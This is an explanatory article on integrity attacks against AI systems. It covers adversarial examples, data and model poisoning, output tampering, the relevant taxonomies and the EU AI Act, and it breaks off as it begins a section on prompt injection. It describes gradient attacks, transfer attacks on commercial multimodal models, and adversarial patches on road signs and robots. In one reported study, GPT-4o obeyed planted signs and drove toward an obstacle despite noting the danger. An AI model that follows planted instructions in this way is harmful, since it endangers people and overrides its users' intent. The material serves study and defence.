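# Integrity attacks on AI systems through inputs, parameters and outputs

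## What integrity means for an AI system and where it can be broken

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts each parameter to reduce the model's errors. Developers then store the parameters in a file, and the model uses them to compute an output from each new input. A classifier turns an image or a transaction record into a score. A large language model turns text into probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it picks a fragment, appends it and runs the model again.

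A model's output has no effect until a person or program acts on it. A radiologist reads a score, or a payment processor compares it with a threshold. In an agent (software that lets a language model take actions), a program finds the tool call, the structured part of the response that specifies an action, and runs that action. An attacker who wants a wrong decision can therefore attack the data a model reads (the input level), its stored numbers (the parameter level), or the result after the model has produced it (the output level).

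### One payment, three ways through

Take a bank that screens payments with a very small model. The model reads two numbers: x1, how unusual the amount is for the account on a scale from 0 to 1, and x2, which is 1 for a new payee and 0 for a known one. It computes

s = sigmoid(2·x1 + 1·x2 − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameters are 2, 1 and −2. The bank's payment system blocks a payment when s is 0.5 or above, which happens exactly when the sum inside the brackets is zero or more. A payment of a very unusual amount to a new payee, x = (1, 1), gives a sum of 1 and a score of 0.731, so the system blocks it.

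| What the attacker changes | Sum | Score the payment system receives | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.731 | Blocked |
| Input: x1 from 1 to 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.450 | Allowed |
| Parameter: first weight from 2 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | Allowed |
| Output: 0.731 overwritten with 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Allowed |

The three attacks have the same outcome for this payment but affect the bank's other payments differently. Lowering x1 affects only one transaction. With the first weight at 0.5, the largest sum any payment can reach is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5, so the screen will block nothing until someone restores the weight. Overwriting the score leaves the model and its input unchanged, and the harm lasts as long as the attacker can keep altering results on their way to the payment system.

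### Two uses of the word

Security engineers protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A bank that screens payments with a model loses confidentiality when an outsider learns the model's weights or reads customers' payment records. It loses availability when the model stops returning results or returns them too late to be useful. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, model or outputs without authority, and that the system does what its owner intends.

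The first half of that definition is the classical one. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), the EU law on the security of products with digital elements, requires those products to protect "stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data", along with commands, programs and configuration, against any modification that the user has not authorised. On this view, changing a weight from 2 to 0.5 without permission is an integrity breach, and so is changing it from 2 to 2.0001, even if no decision ever changes.

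Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use the word "integrity" differently from classical auditors. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's objective (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An integrity violation makes a system "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. This category includes poisoning that reduces a model's accuracy across the board. A fraudster who edits a weight in a fraud-screening model to get a payment through commits an integrity violation, while a vandal who scrambles the same file until the model's answers are worthless causes an availability breakdown. A classical auditor would record a loss of integrity in both cases.

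OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its rankings of software security risks, runs the AI Exchange, a community guide to AI security. The guide's *AI Security Overview* follows NIST in separating attacks on the integrity of a model's behaviour ("deceive") from attacks on its availability ("disrupt"). It classifies an attack that makes a model misbehave as "disrupt" when the aim is to upset normal operations.

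The two usages also differ in the opposite case, where nothing has been changed without authorisation. A customer is allowed to send a smaller amount. If a fraudster chooses the amount so that x1 comes out at 0.4, nobody has altered a record, a weight or a score, and an auditor looking only for unauthorised changes would find nothing. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and class it as an integrity attack, because the decision now serves the adversary. The second half of the definition, about what the owner intends, is there to cover such cases, but it is much harder to check. The bank can compare a file of weights with a reference copy bit by bit, but to know whether the screen did what the bank intended with one payment, somebody has to find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

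### What the attacker must reach, and know

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for attacks on predictive systems. Four are control of the training data, the model, the source code, or the data a deployed model reads. The fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' knowledge separately. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters.

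Queries are the easiest form of access to get, since any customer of the bank can make them. A white-box attacker who wants to pay a new payee can solve 2·x1 + 1 < 2 and find that any x1 below 0.5 will work. A black-box attacker who learns only "blocked" or "allowed" can find the same boundary by repeatedly halving the interval, locating it to within about a thousandth in ten tries. If the bank's service returns the score itself, three queries are enough to give a black-box attacker the same knowledge of the parameters as a white-box one. The formula ln(s / (1 − s)) undoes the sigmoid, so scores of 0.119, 0.5 and 0.269 for the payments (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) convert back to the sums −2, 0 and −1, and the three parameters follow by subtraction. Nobody recovers a large neural network this easily, but the example helps explain why the OWASP AI Exchange includes obscuring confidence scores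 and limiting the rate of queries among its controls.

Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. They argue for studying white-box attacks because defences should be tested against the worst possible adversary. A success rate measured with full access to the weights therefore does not apply to an attacker who has only a customer account.

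An attacker who works through the training data must add records before training but does not need access to the running system. Backdoors are the exception. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, so the attacker must control part of the training data and part of a later input.

To change the model file, an attacker needs write access to where the bank stores it or a position earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers of ready-made models have such a position, as do participants in federated learning, where many clients jointly train one model by sending updates to a server. An attacker who wants to get a particular payment through has to know which parameters to change and in which direction, but random values are enough to ruin the payment screening.

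An attacker who can run a program on the same physical machine as a model may also be able to flip individual bits of its weights in memory without permission to write to them. They would first need to work out where the weights are stored.

An attacker needs the least knowledge of the model when they are on the network path, for example in a relay that decrypts and forwards traffic between the model and its user. They have to recognise the score in the response and know that a low score means "allow". Overwriting the score with 0.2 works equally well for a model of any size.

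### Poisoning crosses from data to parameters

Data poisoning, the planting or altering of training examples, spans more than one level because it uses training inputs to change parameters. Suppose the bank retrains its screen on past payments that staff have labelled fraudulent (y = 1) or legitimate (y = 0). Under the standard training rule, each example shifts each weight by −r·(s − y)·x, where x is the input that the weight multiplies and r is a small step size; the constant −2 moves in the same way, with x taken as 1. If an attacker adds one payment of the form (1, 1) with the false label "legitimate", and r is 0.1, all three parameters drop by 0.073 and the score for such payments falls from 0.731 to 0.686. After six such steps, with no honest examples to offset them, the score is 0.472 and the payment goes through.

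The attacker changed a record, and training on that record changed the weights. If the bank later finds and deletes the false record, the weights stay changed until the bank trains the model again. The attack can correctly be classified under data, where the attacker got in, or under parameters, where the damage is.

### How published lists divide the same attacks

The table below matches the three levels to the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's 2023 Machine Learning Security Top 10. The numbers in the NIST column are the last three digits of the identifiers in the taxonomy's index. Data poisoning has its own row for the reason just given.

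| Where the change happens | NIST (2025) | OWASP (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a deployed model | Evasion (022, 025); prompt injection (015, 018) | ML01 Input manipulation |
| Training data, then parameters | Data, clean-label, targeted and backdoor poisoning (012, 013, 021, 023, 024) | ML02 Data poisoning; ML08 Model skewing |
| Parameters directly | Model poisoning (011, 026, 051) | ML10 Model poisoning; partly ML06 Supply chain and ML07 Transfer learning |
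| Output after the model | No entry | ML09 Output integrity |

Prompt injection is the placing of text in content that a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) describes model skewing as poisoning through the feedback that a deployed system collects for its own retraining. The same article calls the tenth risk "Neural Net Reprogramming", while the Japanese edition of the OWASP list calls it "Model Poisoning". In June 2025, NIST announced an error on a page containing part of the index in the report by Vassilev and colleagues, and referred readers to a list of potential updates for a future revision.

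The empty cell matters most. OWASP treats tampering with outputs as a separate machine-learning risk. Security Boulevard gives the examples of a compromised interface that displays false results and an attacker who intercepts results and edits them in transit. *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, refers to only four of the ten entries, including output integrity. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. They leave traditional attacks, including those on the platforms where models run, to older taxonomies. Editing an output in transit seems to belong with these traditional attacks. Their index includes "misaligned outputs" (027), but this refers to an attacker getting the model itself to produce the bad output.

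Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, object to the overlaps in NIST's scheme. NIST gives model poisoning three identifiers, one for each objective it can serve, and lists "misaligned outputs" separately from indirect prompt injection, though they say the two are the same attack from a different perspective. They classify attacks by technique instead and list eleven, none of which alters a finished output. One is Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. The only NIST entry they could match it to is model extraction, the theft of a model.

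The OWASP AI Exchange groups attacks in another way, by when and how the attacker gets in: during development, through ordinary use of the model, or by other routes while the system runs. This puts a weight altered during training in a different group from a weight altered in live memory, which is grouped with the overwritten score.

The division into input, parameter and output levels is therefore one of several. It is useful in practice because each level points to a different thing to protect: incoming data, stored numbers or a message. The levels are harder to separate for poisoning, and also for agents, where one model's output is often the next model's input.

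### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

European law, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their weaknesses. Technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness or university applications. The bank's fraud screen is not automatically one of them, but it is still a useful test of the wording.

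The AI Act's list of attacks does not include output tampering, although the general duty that precedes it mentions "outputs". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the list as non-exhaustive and the duty as covering the whole system, including its network components and the processing of its outputs. They also propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when a system of hand-written rules replaced the model. The overwritten score fails this test, because an attacker on the network path could also overwrite the output of a rule-based system. On their reading, output tampering is therefore an ordinary system vulnerability, which the general duty covers even though the list omits it.

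The edited weight may not count as model poisoning. Nolte and colleagues describe model poisoning as manipulation of the trained model, but Article 15 ties the term to "pre-trained components used in training". A weight changed in a finished model, on disk or in memory, does not obviously fit that wording. Of the bank's three attacks, only the lowered x1 clearly matches an item the article names. Nolte and colleagues also assign accidental faults to the robustness duty in Article 15(4) and deliberate interference to Article 15(5), so the same flipped bit could fall under either paragraph, depending on intent.

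No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, left its wording unchanged but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

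The amending law also confirms a second route to compliance. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act counts as satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the Cyber Resilience Act, that provision applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of the new AI Act deadlines. Since the Cyber Resilience Act protects data in transmission, a provider who takes this route would seem to have to protect a model's output score in transit, which Article 15(5) does not mention.

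Harmonised standards will supply the detail, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

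## Small changes to images, sounds and other inputs that cause errors

To get a payment past the bank's screen, the fraudster had to change one of the model's two inputs from 1 to 0.4. An image classifier takes tens of thousands of numbers as input, one for each colour of each pixel, and an attacker can often change its output without changing any of them enough for a person to notice. The altered image is an adversarial example, which is an input changed, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong.

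The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as large as possible. If L(x, y) is the loss on an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change d that achieves

max L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small. Most researchers measure ‖d‖ either as the largest change to any single number (the L∞ norm) or as the straight-line distance between the two inputs (the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

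### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the effect for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Adding d to the input changes the score by w1·d1 + w2·d2 + … + wn·dn. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then shifts by

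ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|).

With 10,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the shift is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2.0. That can raise the score from 0.27 to 0.73 in a model that ends in a sigmoid, like the bank's. The bank's model has only two inputs, and the same ε would move its sum by at most 0.06.

Random noise of the same size is nearly harmless. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of the 10,000 inputs goes up or down with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift an attacker gets by choosing the direction of each change by the sign of its weight.

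Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s to fool a linear classifier that told them apart. It got 1.6% of the ordinary images wrong and 99% of the altered ones. The changes were visible, at 0.25 on a pixel brightness scale from 0 to 1, but the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular ones are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. This became the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it. Many networks compute a different linear function in each small region of the input space, and if the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually fall in the same region. They did not, and the network behaved less linearly in the direction of the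 attack than in a random direction. So the sum above is exact for linear models but does not explain why deep networks fail, although the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it does work on deep networks.

### Following the gradient

That attack is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker runs the model on x and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find how the loss depends on each parameter, also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which tells the attacker how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image:

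x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the last step as clipping any value that has left the valid range. The attack requires computing only one gradient. With ε = 0.25, it caused a deep network to misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, it produced an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

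Since a deep network's gradient changes from point to point, a single large step can miss the worst input nearby. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps. The attacker starts from x, or from a random point within ε of it, and then repeats three operations: compute the gradient at the current image, move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign, and return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. In symbols,

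xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where "clip" stands for that last operation. One recent attack on commercial models uses ε = 16/255, α = 1/255 and 300 rounds. A value can reach its limit in 16 rounds, and the remaining ones let the attacker reverse earlier moves as the gradient changes.

According to the NIST taxonomy, images suit these methods because their values vary continuously. Sound waves also vary continuously, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) cites work in which Carlini and Wagner made sounds that mislead speech transcription. Discrete inputs, such as the bytes of a program, can't be changed by tiny fractions, so attackers combine gradients with search. The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the gradient to choose promising positions and replacement values, then tries several candidates and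 keeps the one that best serves the attacker.

### Attacking a model without its parameters

An attacker who can only query a model can still estimate its gradient if the service returns scores. They raise one pixel value slightly, query again and measure how much the score changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the full gradient for a single step would take about that many queries. Random search takes fewer queries. Square Attack, for instance, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss goes up.

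An attacker can avoid even these queries by building the adversarial example on a substitute model they have full access to, then using it on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial images against one network, and 40.9% of them also fooled a second network trained differently.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial language models that also read images. Such models typically pass an image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers describing its content. Jia and colleagues adjusted a source photograph until five openly available models encoded it much like an unrelated target photograph. At each step they averaged the gradient over copies with different brightness and colour balance, so that the change would not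 depend on the peculiarities of one encoder. They then had each commercial model describe the altered photograph and the target. GPT-4o compared the two descriptions, and a similarity of at least 0.5 counted as success.

In August 2026 tests using 1,000 pairs of photographs per model, the attack succeeded in 81.2% of cases on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. Its average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, applying JPEG compression to the images first reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six filters reduced it to 58.7%.

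These rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the judge only has to find the same main subject in both descriptions. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used a threshold of 0.9 for a similar attack and reported success rates of 3.3% to 15.0% on the commercial models tested. An attacker is therefore much less likely to make a model report one exact detail than to make it misidentify the main subject.

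An attack's success also depends on which substitute models the attacker uses and how many. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) altered images to get purchasing agents past a price limit. The attack worked on GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time with one substitute model, 41% with two and 45% with four. It worked 82% of the time on CLIP, the encoder family its substitutes relied on, but only 39% to 52% of the time on encoders of other designs. Newer models may be somewhat harder to fool in this way. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models to transferred attacks that alter an image and its caption together.

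### Road signs and commercial cars

An attacker targeting a car's vision system usually has to print the change and put it by the road, because they cannot edit the camera's image files directly. The camera then records it from varying distances and angles, in changing light, with blur and sensor noise. A change of a few brightness steps is lost under these conditions, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones.

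Attackers prepare for the street by optimising over many conditions at once, which researchers call expectation over transformation:

max E[L(T(x + d), y)].

Here T is a random resizing, rotation or change of lighting, and E is the average over many draws of T. The attacker is usually limited in where the image can change, rather than in how much. Within a sticker or a poster, the attacker may choose any colours a printer can reproduce.

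The best-known road-sign attack, RP2 (2018), misled a recognition system with printed black-and-white stickers on traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested RP2 and two later attacks on four recent car models from top-selling US brands. They made stickers to hide STOP signs and 25 mph signs, using two open detectors as stand-ins for the cars' own systems, and drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 never worked and two worked every time, both against the same car's STOP-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

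Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past its location, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work every time the car might recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If a car had ten independent chances to recognise a sign, and each attack worked with probability 0.5 on each chance, the hiding attack would succeed with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the fake sign with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Successive camera frames are not really independent, but the calculation shows how one attack can fail and the other succeed even when both work equally well on single images.

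In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detectors mistake for traffic signs. The pictures fooled research detectors 83.3% of the time across tests at different distances, angles and light levels. The team also drove two commercial cars past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each set-up, and the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false warning of children crossing in 97% of the runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that one of the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

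The result is more worrying than the 6.67% reported by Wang and colleagues, but it concerns what the cars displayed, not how they drove. Ma and colleagues studied the driving in a simulator, where their fake STOP sign caused a needless stop in all ten runs and three earlier versions of the attack caused none. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised their fake sign from as far as 30 metres away but one of the earlier fakes only from about 15, which leaves too little time to affect the car's decision.

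### From a fooled detector to a fooled vehicle

A car's detector passes its results to software that tracks objects over time, plans a path and controls the wheels, and a mistake can disappear at any of these stages. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of its objects could have no effect on the complete driving system. It also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

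An attacker who can adjust to the victim's responses has an advantage over one who places a fixed sticker. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows adversarial patches on a screen, switching between them based on where the car is going. On 34 of 39 simulated routes, the car ended up at the destination the attacker had chosen. The physical tests used a small model car.

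Some attacks target the camera hardware rather than the scene. *AD²* (2026) describes one that blurs the image by using sound to disturb the stabiliser's motion sensors, and another that uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image.

### Robots that act on what they see

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements directly. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, standing in the workspace of a real robot arm that ran OpenVLA-7B, an open model of this type. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. It was kept roughly facing the camera, which is close to the best case for an attacker.

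Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a robot arm putting bread in a basket moved to a position the attacker had chosen whenever a printed patch came into view, and resumed its task when the patch was gone. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with access to the model's parameters, and 79.3% of the time without it, using physical patches. On the same measure, the rate was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an unoptimised patch, so optimising the patch accounts for about half of the 79.3%.

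Patches can also transfer between robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made without access to the robot's model caused every real-world run to fail, though these runs were assessed only qualitatively. According to the paper, transfer is harder in the physical world than in simulation because real scenes have more clutter, blur and distortion, and because the smoothing of a real arm's movements partly corrects bad decisions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tries to get around such differences by optimising a single patch to disturb the last internal values a substitute model computes before it produces an action, without specifying a particular wrong movement.

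Many results in this area come from simulation alone. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists some attacks as physically tested and others only as "physically realizable" or "physically transferable", labels that can apply even if nobody has made a physical version of the attack.

An attacker may not need an optimised pattern to mislead a robot whose planner can read; a printed sign may be enough. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with words such as "proceed onward" in front of a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for an obstacle. GPT-4o issued a command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL, an open model, were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. GPT-4o's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the danger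 of a collision but still concluded that the sign made it safe to move. The attack is prompt injection through a camera, but it also borrows from adversarial examples by searching over colours as well as words, using only queries to the model. In a simulated drone-landing task, better colours raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 25.5% to 72.75%.

An attack that uses a readable sign does not always succeed. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that robot planners often mentioned a planted note in their reasoning without following it, and almost never followed a note they had not mentioned.

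### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues computed a new adversarial version of each example during training and minimised the average of the ordinary and adversarial losses. The network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected, because the effects of random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out.

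The attack in that test was the same single-step method that the network had trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with the stronger version that became standard, which puts projected gradient descent inside the training loop:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ],

where θ stands for the parameters. The inner part finds the worst change to each example, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

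Researchers have often overestimated such defences. Some make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so a gradient attack fails and the model appears safe. To detect this, Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack. They re-tested more than 50 defended models and found, according to *Auto-ART*, that the reported accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points too high for most of them.

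*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the AutoAttack results of 186 adversarially trained models and compares their accuracy on unaltered ("clean") images with that of ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images, and 75.28% when AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The averages are much worse, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000.

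| Test images and L∞ limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost against a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The last column is approximate because Bunzel had to use a closely related architecture as the match for many models. The robust accuracies apply only to changes up to the stated limit. Jia and colleagues allow changes of up to 16/255, and a printed patch is not bound by the limit.

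### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can show that a model fails but cannot prove that no better attack exists. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee. Take any classifier f, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, and answer with the class that f returns most often. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) writes this smoothed classifier as

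g(x) = the class k with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = k.

A small change to x barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) uses.

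With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, moves each value by only about 0.4/255. An attacker who moves every value by 4/255, the ImageNet limit in the table, produces a change of length 6.1, more than ten times the radius.

More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the method's maximum radius at about 4σ. The radius is capped because the defender has to estimate p_A from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. In the same paper, raising σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10 increased the average radius for correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier got fewer images right.

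*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied randomized smoothing to ImageNet, where earlier methods could not provide guarantees. Because the method relies on sampling, its guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. With Gaussian noise, it covers only changes measured by L2 distance, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out. A sticker covering a tenth of a road sign changes the image by far more than the guarantee allows.

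### Do real attackers need small changes?

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) criticizes the whole field on the grounds that a fraudster cares whether a change works, not whether it is imperceptible, and that a real attacker has to get past a complete system, not a single model. There is good evidence for this criticism. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, summed up their findings as "Real attackers don't compute gradients", and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes the same view of software that monitors networks for break-ins. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated Apruzzese and colleagues' point that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such software. Outsiders normally cannot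 query it, and changes that require no knowledge of the model are much easier to make.

Published "real-world" cases do not refute this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a list of them, mostly from the public collection of MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

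The evidence against the objection is about what attackers could do, not what they have been caught doing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients, but notes that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Jia and colleagues built their images with only open models and computing time, without access to the commercial models. Successful attacks of this kind may also leave little trace because the input looks normal, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a crude attack.

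Inconspicuous changes are useful to an attacker when a person also sees the model's input. A driver or a traffic authority would soon notice a false STOP sign, but might ignore a picture that resembles street art. Inconspicuous changes are least useful against automatic payment screening, where no person sees what a fraudster submits.

An attacker who can make large changes can do everything that an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can, and more. The best CIFAR-10 model's 75.28% accuracy under the 8/255 limit is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against a less restricted attacker.

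## Instructions hidden in content that a language model reads

In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions and puts them where a language model will read them. This can be much simpler than misleading an image classifier, which requires searching for pixel changes that raise the model's error. The printed signs that got GPT-4o to drive towards an obstacle were one form of prompt injection, but most research concerns web pages, emails and shared documents.

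### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each run, the software around the model joins several texts into one sequence: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, then the user's message, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the task requires. The model then computes

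P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

where t₁ to tₙ are all the tokens in the sequence, whoever wrote them. Special markers show where the user's message starts and where a document ends, and training makes the model give them weight. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect the result through the same arithmetic as the words around them. A well-chosen sentence in a document can outweigh them.

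Database programmers had a similar problem, called SQL injection. They dealt with it by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models don't have separate channels for instructions and data.

A model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users sometimes want it to follow them. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following its manual. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user intended, and this part of integrity is hard to check.

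*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls an injection direct when the user supplies the malicious instructions, such as a customer persuading a shop's chatbot to give an unauthorised discount. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in outside content that the model reads while working for the user, and the user is usually the victim.

### From a planted sentence to an action

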